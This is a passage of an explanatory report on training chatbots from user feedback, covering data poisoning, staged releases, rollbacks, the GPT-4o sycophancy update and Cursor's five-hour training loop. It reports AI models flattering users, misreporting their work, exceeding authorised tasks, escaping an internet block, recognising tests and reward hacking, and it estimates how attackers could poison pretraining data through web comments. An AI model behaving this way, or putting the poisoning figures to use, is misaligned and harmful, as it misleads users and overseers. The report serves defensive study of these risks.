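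Later experiments used setups closer to feedback. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write the lists of numbers itself, while a second copy of the same model, instructed to love an animal, only judged which lists the student should prefer. Training on these choices shifted the student towards the judge's animal. The main experiment ranked the lists by the judge's internal probabilities, and the group ran only preliminary tests in which the judge stated its choice in words. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar effect when a judge's scores served as rewards. They established the effect in 17 of 46 usable variants, and it was often tiny. They illustrate one effect size as a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animals' names. They detected no transfer when the judge came from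 a different model family.

These results give no reason to expect hidden traits in ordinary user ratings, because those ratings come from people and not from a copy of the chatbot. The results matter when a developer uses a related model to write or score training answers, which is tempting when there are a million ratings to process. If that model already has an unwanted trait, reviewers may not notice it by reading the model's answers. Using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution, but the developer also has to test how the new checkpoint behaves.

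### Web comments that bypass the review

An attacker can avoid all these checks by leaving text on the web for developers to collect as pre-training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of this text reaches the training data. For comments under articles and blog posts, the estimate is the product of three probabilities.

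They first searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages that many developers use, and detected comment systems on 3.4% of them. Next, they simulated an attack by replacing existing comments in their copies of the pages with short poisoned questions and answers. When software extracted the main text from each page, 71.9% of these comments survived. Finally, they ran the pages through the filters of an openly documented training dataset. Of the pages, 28.8% passed basic rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of the remainder passed a test for English, and 47.1% of those passed a test of quality. Together the filters let through 5.5%. The overall estimate is

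3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned pages into the training data, an attacker would therefore have to try about 250 / 0.00134, or 186,000 pages. But 96.6% of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who looked for comment sections first would need to leave only about 6,300 comments, which a program could do.

The filters in this chain assess whole pages, so a poisoned comment can pass if the article above it is good enough. Pages with ordinary comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned comments. The estimate could still be too high, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where spam filters and moderators would have removed some comments. Other developers may also filter their data differently.

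Text that gets into the training data doesn't necessarily change the model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the data, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on clean data turned both models into assistants, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. Even the smallest share, 0.001%, would be roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival test, so the figure of 250 shouldn't be applied to this kind of attack.

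A company that reviews user feedback carefully can still take in the same false claim from a comment section. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added.

### Who decides what counts as bad feedback

BlenderBot's data show that reasonable people can often disagree about whether a response is bad. Xu and colleagues had paid workers re-examine responses that users had complained about, with three workers voting on each. The workers found nothing wrong with 38.4% of the responses users had called off topic, 45.8% of those called inappropriate and 53.2% of those called nonsensical.

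Some of these complaints were surely jokes or mistakes, but others may have been right, since someone who belongs to the group a remark insults may recognise the insult when three strangers don't. The figures don't show which happened more often, because the study had no more authoritative judgment than the workers' to check the complaints against. Yet the workers' majority vote supplied the most influential labels for the reward model, and so helped determine what the next chatbot learned.

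Filters that remove users based on how often they disagree with predicted ratings can do more harm. Suppose a nurse rates ten answers, four of them about a drug whose dosage the chatbot gets wrong. Most people don't know the right dosage and have given those answers a thumbs-up, so the filter's model predicts approval. The nurse disagrees with the model on those four and on one other answer. If the developer tries to exclude trolls by removing everyone who disagrees more than 40% of the time, all ten of her ratings are discarded, including the four that could have corrected the error.

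Ju and colleagues suggested that willing users might judge one another's feedback, much as Wikipedia's editors deal with vandalism, but they did not test the idea. This would bring in people who know more than a randomly chosen reviewer, but it would also give attackers a reason to volunteer.

A developer can limit the damage by looking more closely at feedback when there is disagreement, instead of deleting it. The nurse's ratings would then go to a pharmacist, who could check the dosage in a minute. The developer could also keep the feedback it rejects, count it by subject and language, and have qualified people read a sample. If most of the rejected complaints about one drug come from nurses, the developer should check the chatbot's answer before assuming the nurses are wrong.

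## Testing the new version, releasing it in stages and rolling it back

Reviewers can approve every rating in a batch and still not know how a model trained on it will behave. Ratings that are each sensible can together produce bad behavior, and some poisoned data will get past the filters. The developer therefore trains the new checkpoint and tests it while the old one still serves users, so that the developer can find faults before they harm anyone.

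### From fixed tests to full release

The developer usually starts with a fixed set of test questions so that it can compare the two checkpoints on the same questions. Suppose the old checkpoint answers 912 of 1,000 questions about drug doses correctly and the new one only 871. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, so the update has probably damaged something. A fixed set gives repeatable evidence about faults that somebody thought to test for, but little about others. General scores can also stay the same after poisoning that affects a single subject.

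OpenAI uses its own test sets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, as a proxy for how useful a model will be. In spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company also measured invented facts and deception, but mainly to track its progress.

The developer can also use the batch to choose further test questions. If an unusual number of ratings concern painkillers, the developer can ask both checkpoints a hundred questions about painkillers. If the old one recommends a particular brand in 10 answers and the new one does so in 60, someone should find out why before release.

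Expert testers then talk to the candidate model at length. They can follow up on a strange answer, or notice that the model has started to agree with users more than it should. But a small team can hold only a limited number of conversations, and a tester's feeling that something is wrong is hard to weigh against good test scores.

In the next stage, an A/B test, the developer gives the new checkpoint to a small, randomly chosen share of users and leaves the rest with the old one. The developer has to compare the two groups over the same days because people's questions change over time, with more about calculus in exam season, for example. The comparison is the first evidence from real use. It shows which version people rate higher and use more, but not whether the advice they liked was right.

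If the comparison goes well, the developer widens access in steps. How much this helps depends on how common a fault is. Suppose again that a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day and gives a wrong dosage in one of every 100,000, and that one in 100 of the people affected reports it. On average, about 100 people will get the wrong dosage before the first report arrives, however small the first group of users is. A smaller group only takes longer to get there:

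| Share of users with the new version | Wrong dosages per day | Average wait for the first report | Wrong dosages during a one-day rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 days | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 days | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 1 day | 100 |

A staged release helps after a fault is reported, because fewer people are using the faulty version while the developer withdraws it. A small first stage also works well for finding common faults, which appear within hours, but a developer who widens access after three uneventful days has learned very little about rare ones.

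According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, the company released the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow over the coming days. Developers can also stage access by capability. Before the launch, OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first and to more defenders later.

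Monitoring continues after release, but an alarm helps only if someone acts on it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got round a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Users would keep talking to a released model during a similar delay.

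### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of how it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, one that habitually flattered and agreed with users, despite testing it first. The update combined the reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. The company had seen saved memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so broadly.

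It isn't clear how new OpenAI's use of ratings was. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used them this way. But in its first account, OpenAI described ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models how to behave.

The candidate did well on the fixed tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company's ongoing research on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, was not yet part of the process.

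OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable. By then, VentureBeat (2025) reported, there were widespread complaints that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault that lasted only days could reach many of them.

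The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and part of the training had already rewarded answers that users liked. If users give flattery a thumbs-up during training, they will also do so in the test.

Average ratings also hide the danger of flattery to a small number of users. Suppose 99 users in 100 enjoy a little extra praise, but the other is thinking of stopping his medication and the model tells him this is a brave choice. The average rating goes up, and he may have given the model a higher rating too. A longer trial might have shown some users tiring of the praise, and OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

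The earlier safeguards would not have helped much. The ratings came from real people who meant them, so there was no campaign for a quarantine window to expose and no fake accounts to remove. A reviewer reading the ratings one by one would have found many ordinary cases of people thanking a chatbot for being kind. The developer had to notice what the ratings rewarded as a whole, and this first became visible in the trained model's behaviour.

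Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and user comparisons over its testers' judgment, and with hindsight that is hard to dispute. But OpenAI didn't say in its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A company would need to know this before deciding how much weight to give testers' unease.

OpenAI promised to give such hunches more weight and to treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process, and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In some cases, volunteers would try a new version before launch and comment on it. But volunteers are more likely than most users to be enthusiasts, so they may miss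 problems that upset other users.

OpenAI also communicated poorly about the April update. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it in advance, and its release notes gave too little information. The company promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Users who know that a model has just changed can connect a strange answer with the update and report it.

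### Narrow training with broad effects

OpenAI concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. Research on emergent misalignment supports this. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This wider effect did not appear when the request made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a harmless purpose, such as a lesson on security.

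Later researchers have reproduced the effect with other models and kinds of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes training Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, on risky financial data. The share of misaligned answers in a wider test rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a separate test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

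The team also tried to correct the model by steering it towards honesty, which means altering its internal activity as it writes. Both versions of the method raised its honesty well above the original level, but even with the more effective one, 20.8% of answers in the alignment test were misaligned. A patch may therefore not remove this kind of damage if a developer discovers it after release.

A real batch of feedback is unlikely to do so much damage, because a few hundred bad ratings would be mixed with many ordinary ones, whereas the team chose risky data on purpose. The experiment shows only that damage can spread to subjects far from the one the training covered. An update that concerns only code could therefore change what a model tells people about money or medicine, and a developer who tests only its coding would miss the change.

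The damage also shows up far more on some test questions than on others, so a short test may happen to contain only questions on which the model still behaves well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict the scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. They also tried different training schedules to find one that taught the narrow task equally well with less general harm, but found no strong example. Changing the schedule therefore doesn't remove the need for a broad test.

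One possible reason is that training makes a model generally bad more easily than it makes it bad in just one respect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites earlier findings that fit this idea. Independently trained models shifted in nearly the same internal direction, and training on different narrow tasks changed overlapping parts of the weights.

Developers therefore need to run all their tests after every update, including those on subjects the update didn't touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two of its models, covers health, invented facts, deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). It also covers how the models perform in cases that users flagged. Even if a developer doesn't trust a complaint enough to train on it, staff can work out the right answer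 and add the question to the tests.

### How many test prompts are enough

Suppose a new checkpoint gives a dangerous answer to one ordinary prompt in 1,000. If the developer tries *n* prompts at random, the chance that none of them brings out the fault is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995,

or about 3,000 prompts. For other rare faults, one can simply divide 3 by the rate: a fault that occurs once in 100,000 prompts takes about 300,000.

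The people or software grading the answers also have to recognise the dangerous ones. If they miss half, the developer needs 6,000 prompts instead of 3,000. Showing that the update is to blame takes many more prompts. If the old checkpoint fails once in 1,000 prompts and the new one twice, the developer needs about 23,500 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

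The same arithmetic limits what a perfect score can prove. If a model passes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 3%, and after 3,000 such runs it could still be one in 1,000.

Different tests of the same model may also give different answers. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. But Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than the earlier model to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. Both results can be right, because a model may respect one kind of limit and ignore another. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that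 an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

All these calculations assume that ordinary prompts can reveal the fault. If a backdoor responds only to a particular string of ten letters, the failure rate on ordinary prompts is practically zero, so three million clean answers are no more reassuring than three thousand. Guessing the string is hopeless because there are about 141 trillion possibilities in lower-case letters alone. The developer has a better chance of finding it before training, because an attacker who needs 250 poisoned examples has to put the trigger in all of them, and software can search the batch for odd strings that recur. An ordinary-looking phrase, like the one Sanderson and colleagues used, would be harder to find.

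A test can itself trigger different behaviour if the model recognises it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on OpenAI's safety report, quotes OpenAI as reporting more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised tests than it had seen in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Real users' prompts may be harder for a model to tell from normal use than invented ones, and OpenAI included difficult requests from its own products when it tested GPT-6 Astra. But a model could still recognise a test from other clues, such as tools that don't quite work like real ones.

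### What a rollback restores

A rollback brings back any faults that the update had fixed, and it doesn't undo what people have already done on the faulty model's advice. If GPT-4o flattered someone into leaving a job, restoring the earlier version didn't reverse that decision. Insecure code that the model wrote stays in a customer's software until somebody replaces it. The developer can at least record which checkpoint gave each answer, so that it can warn people who received harmful advice, such as a wrong drug dosage.

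Rolling back a model may not remove the notes it saved about users. If a flattering version saved a note that a user has a rare gift for picking shares, the restored checkpoint will still receive that note at the start of the next conversation. The developer may therefore have to review or delete notes saved while the faulty version was in service.

The feedback from those days is a more serious problem for the next update. Suppose users gave 200,000 thumbs-up to flattering answers in four days. The rollback does not delete these ratings. If they go into the next batch, training will reward the same flattery again in a version that the developer believes it has repaired. To prevent this, the developer has to record which checkpoint produced each rated answer. It can then leave out the faulty version's ratings or keep only the complaints.

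Poison from an earlier update is harder to remove. Suppose hostile ratings went into the February update but had no visible effect until after the March update, as can happen with the dormant poison that Sanderson and colleagues described. If the developer goes back to the February checkpoint, the model seems to behave normally again, but the poison is still in its weights. Without a record of which ratings each update used, the developer won't know to go back to January instead.

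An old checkpoint must also work with everything that has changed since it was last deployed, such as new tools and standing instructions. The emergency instructions that OpenAI wrote to make GPT-4o less flattering, for instance, might have made a version without that problem too cold. A developer can find such problems by practising a rollback when nothing is wrong.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

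In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. It had planned to release the model in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

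The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was less prone to stopping before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls laziness. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the model's permission. A developer that rewards finished tasks may get more persistence and more overstepping. The reports don't connect the faults with user feedback, but a model that learns from customer satisfaction could face the same pressure, since customers see the finished work and may not see how the model produced it.

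The decision differs from the one OpenAI faced with GPT-4o. In 2025, the company had good scores and a few uneasy testers. In 2026, the new model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the company didn't publicly name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after several of its models had reached outside systems without permission. Holding back the model shows that its pre-release checks can stop a launch, but it didn't test OpenAI's promise to block one on its testers' judgement alone.

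OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. On 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, nearly two months after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable systems, which it had paused after the 20 September incident, and had cut off their internet access.

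Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed the gate with a related weakness. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Because this comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell from it whether OpenAI reduced the fault or decided to accept what remained.

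## Updating a model every few hours

Cursor can replace its coding model, Composer, nine times in two days, which is how long OpenAI watched its sycophantic GPT-4o update before acting. Jackson and colleagues described Cursor's process in March 2026, and their account is the best evidence so far that a language model can improve by learning from its users this quickly.

### Cursor's two loops

Cursor calls its method real-time reinforcement learning (RL). In each five-hour cycle, it collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current checkpoint, turns their reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It deploys the new checkpoint if its test suites show no significant decline.

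One of the suites, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median request is 390 characters and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two well-known public tests. Cursor also tests behaviour separately, for example by checking whether the model starts editing code when the user has only asked a question.

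Composer learned most of its programming before it had any users, partly in simulated coding environments. A simulator can copy a programmer's computer fairly well but not the programmer, so Cursor also wants to train on real use. Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, said in the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that live training can't create a good model from scratch, because nobody would use a bad one and it would get no feedback. Live training is also inefficient. In a simulator, a model can try the same task 16 times and training can compare the attempts, whereas a real user's request produces only one. Feedback from real use is also noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

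Cursor had first used the method, in cycles of up to two hours, for its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. For example, if users accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions, the new model would make 79, and users would still accept about 30 but reject 49 instead of 70.

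Cursor could have achieved something similar without changing the model's weights. In 2022, a programmer found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate program to estimate from 11 features whether a suggestion was worth showing, and hid those scoring below 15%. A developer can undo a filter like that by changing one number. Cursor changed the model instead because the model already had much more information about the code than such a filter could.

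### What the reported gains show

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time RL made edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and waiting time by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error.

Chance is probably not the main problem. If users kept 80% of edits before the training and 81.8% after it, a test with about 7,300 edits per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more edits if some users keep nearly everything and others almost nothing, but a product of Cursor's size can collect them quickly.

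The choice of measures matters more, because kept edits and dissatisfied follow-ups are also training signals. The test therefore mainly shows that training improved what it rewarded. Users may keep insecure code because they don't notice the flaw, and a dissatisfied user who gives up sends no follow-up. To find out whether the code itself improved, someone would have to review samples from both versions without knowing which was which.

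The reported gain is also the total from an unstated number of updates. If there were 20, each added about 0.09 percentage points in the example above, and a test would need about three million edits per version to detect a change that small. The checks between cycles can stop an update that breaks something, but they will usually miss one that makes the model slightly worse. A five-hour loop completes 144 cycles in 30 days. If each cycle made the model 0.1% worse at some task, it would be 13% worse by the end, although no single update looked alarming. Comparing each new version with a fixed baseline, such as last month's checkpoint, would reveal the decline.

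### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues disclosed two cases of reward hacking, in which Composer earned better training scores in ways they hadn't intended. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

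Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task that the model completes one time in five, an honest attempt earns

0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6

on average. A broken call earns nothing, which is better than −0.6. The model doesn't need a plan to learn this. Training makes failed attempts less likely and leaves broken calls alone, so on hard tasks the broken calls gradually take up a larger share of what the model does. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. If they now earn −1, the honest attempt is the better choice again. The company hasn't said how it noticed the problem.

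The second case was harder to recognise because good programmers also ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The reward function never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate. It hasn't published the new function.

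Tab's rewards also let the model avoid a penalty by doing nothing. This is deliberate, and it is right for a model that interrupts people as they type. Composer's users have asked for work, so its rewards shouldn't treat doing nothing as neutral. Both hacks led to an outcome that the reward treated as neutral. A designer should therefore list every way a session can end, including sessions that the software discards, and work out the reward for each.

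### Whether real users expose cheating sooner

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack effectively serves as a bug report.

The argument works for tricks that depend on the simulator. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how a deleted function had been declared. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library's interface. The first trick would be useless to someone who wants a new feature, because there is no deleted original to recover. Cassano also told Sequoia Capital that models sometimes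 recognise a fake environment and behave differently in it.

But Cursor did catch these tricks in simulated training, with monitoring software that uses AI agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes two more habits that the model developed in simulated training, which were putting long passages of reasoning into code comments and using no tool except the terminal. The developers noticed and added rewards to correct such habits. Developers can therefore detect cheating in a simulator if they read the transcripts as well as the scores.

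Real users did not clearly expose the two live hacks either. Cursor says it caught the needless questions through monitoring, not complaints. Users who encountered a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor discarded those sessions. When users like a fault, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, having more users only reinforces it.

Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the hacks happened because the reward didn't capture it. Live training replaces simulated users with real ones, but what the software records still differs from what those users want. Users also have to put up with each new hack until somebody fixes it.

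### Why a quarantine window makes training harder

Cursor's main reason for speed is technical. Its training method estimates how to change the weights from actions the model took and the rewards they earned. The rule behind it is

∇*J* = average of (∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*) × *R*),

where *J* is the expected reward, *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R* is the reward, and ∇ means the direction in which to change the weights. The average has to be over actions chosen by the model that is being trained. Data that meet this condition are on-policy. After an update, the stored actions come from a slightly different model.

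Training can correct for the difference by giving each old action a new weight. Suppose an old checkpoint made edits in 90 of 100 sessions and asked a question in the other ten, while the current one does each half the time. Each old question then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each old edit 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. The ten question sessions now carry half of the total weight, and by a common rule of thumb the 100 old sessions give about as much information as 36 fresh ones. A malicious rating in one of those ten sessions would also count five times.

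Longer responses make this much worse, because the ratios multiply. If each of 200 tokens has become 5% more likely, the whole response would count more than 17,000 times (1.05²⁰⁰). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes avoiding such extremes by calculating the ratio for each token separately and leaving out tokens whose ratio falls outside set limits. A developer who delays using feedback for safety reasons could have to discard much of it to keep training stable if the delay is long enough.

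Other developers also try to keep their data fresh, even when they train without live users. The system in *MintAct* (2026) limits the queue of waiting examples so they don't get too stale. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), training continues while the model works on its practice tasks, and the average token comes from a model five versions behind. A 30-day quarantine window in Cursor's loop would put the data 144 versions behind. The gap is wide, although the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because one of Cursor's large updates may change a model more than one of Beam's does.

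The conflict arises only if the developer updates the model while waiting. If the developer leaves the model unchanged for the whole month, even the oldest ratings are of outputs from the checkpoint it is about to train. But the developer then gets about 12 updates a year instead of about 1,750, and the data support only a limited change each time.

A developer can also train a reward model on month-old ratings and use it to score new answers from the current checkpoint. The answers are then on-policy, even though the ratings are old. But the reward model predicts users' ratings imperfectly, so training may exploit its mistakes, and a coding task again needs a simulated copy of the codebase. Alternatively, the developer could train the model within hours on whether its tool calls were valid, which software can check immediately, while ratings and complaints stay in quarantine.

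Updating every few hours also means that the reward can include only consequences that appear in that time. An edit that survives for five hours may still cause a crash the next week. Composer now usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the wait will grow as agents take on longer jobs. In about one in five of Beam's training steps, at least one practice run had taken over six hours, which is longer than a Composer cycle. Solar Open 2's developers warn of a related problem at the start of training. Short attempts finish first, so a system that trains on results in the order they arrive may learn a false connection between length and reward.

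For this reason, Cassano expects the interval at Cursor to grow. The company was shortening the interval to make training more stable while it worked out the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again for longer tasks. Five hours is therefore a compromise for the tasks people gave Composer in early 2026.

### Other fast loops

Outside recommendation and advertising, few developers have documented anything comparable. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers open-source software for a loop like Tab's. A coding assistant suggests a completion, the user accepts or rejects it, and the system updates the model and immediately sends it back to the assistant. An A/B test after this training determines whether the model should go into production. Users therefore give feedback on versions that haven't yet passed that test, which makes this loop closer to live learning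 than Composer's. The guide shows how to build such a loop but doesn't establish that any large service runs one.

GitHub updates its model for a similar task less often. It has improved Copilot's next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change, through several major model updates since launch, using reinforcement learning among other methods. In published research on learning from chatbot conversations, such as Meta's work on BlenderBot 3x, researchers also trained new versions in batches.

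The evidence for weekly updates to xAI's Grok is weaker because it comes from secondary accounts. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* says that the model, a public beta from February 2026, updates its capabilities weekly from real-world use. BestHub's *Grok 4.20 Returns* repeats the claim but notes that the model came out without an official blog post. Neither account establishes that users' feedback changes Grok's weights every week, since a company can also improve a product weekly by changing its instructions or tools.

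Feedback from Cursor's users has taken longer to reach Grok. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says that Cursor and Grok's developer trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. It doesn't mention real-time RL. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and on 30 November the editor became Grok Build, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). In the July announcement, Cursor promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether Cursor still updates Composer every five hours.

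### What makes a five-hour loop tolerable

Composer has a narrow job, so there are fewer subjects on which users can teach it something false. Much of its work is also easy to check, because a program can fail to compile or fail its tests. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug can't test the answer this way. Composer's users can also read its changes before accepting them and can usually restore the old code. Cursor sells subscriptions to individuals and teams, so it should be able to trace suspicious feedback to particular accounts, though it hasn't said whether it does this before training.

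The automatic tests are the main protection users have against a bad update, but they become less reliable if their material gets into the training data. The Composer 2 report claimed that CursorBench completely avoids this overlap because its tasks come from the company's own sessions. Four months later, Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally got into Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unclear size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the data for future models and began a larger revision of the benchmark. Composer's live loop, which the disclosure did not concern, could develop the same problem if it trained on sessions in which Cursor's engineers work on that codebase.

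A five-hour cycle also leaves very little time to discover an attack. If a developer has a 10% chance of discovering a campaign each day, it has about a 2% chance of doing so within one cycle. Attackers get a new checkpoint several times a day and can see whether their last attempt worked. A group that kept only insecure versions of Composer's code, for instance, would look like satisfied customers, and Cursor's large batches might not dilute their feedback.

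Cursor hasn't published any test of its loop against coordinated false feedback. It also hasn't said how often its checks reject a checkpoint, how often it has rolled one back, or how long users had the versions with the two reward hacks. A developer could run such a test without endangering customers by replaying stored sessions through a copy of the loop and adding a few hundred from simulated attackers. After every cycle, it would measure how often the model writes the insecure code when an ordinary user asks for a program. It should then continue the cycles with only honest feedback to see whether that rate falls. Outside researchers could try the same on a small model with RLinf's software, though they would have to guess at Cursor's rewards and filters.

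## What continual learning would expose again

Cursor's loop still leaves a gap between learning and release, though only of hours. Some researchers want to close that gap so that a model gets better at a job while doing it, as a new employee does. They call this continual learning, which means gaining knowledge and skills after release without losing earlier ones. It would bring back dangers that batched updates reduce, and how many depends largely on where the system stores what it learns.

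### The case for learning on the job

In June 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data. They train models on huge numbers of tasks whose results software can check, and they expect general ability to follow. Patel thinks that for this training to work, the model must also be able to attempt each task thousands of times from the same starting point, because models need far more practice than people do.

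A thousand copies of a model can each try to repair the same broken program, but Amazon would block them if they all practised on its real checkout page. Patel suggests that this is one reason models have been slow to learn to use websites. A developer can build an imitation shop, but nobody can build an imitation of an election or a young rocket company and run it a thousand times, and the real outcome may take years to arrive. A model would have to learn this kind of work from a few real attempts, which happen after release.

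Patel says 30 to 50% of a company's computing power goes to serving users, and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more case studies in class but never does an internship.

He overstates the waste, since OpenAI, Anthropic and others already train later versions on some of their users' conversations. But a conversation seldom records what happened after it ended. If a model drafts a contract in March and a court invalidates it in November, nothing in the March conversation shows the mistake.

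Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer. On Patel's podcast, he described a future system as a very able beginner that would go out and learn many jobs rather than already know how to do them all.

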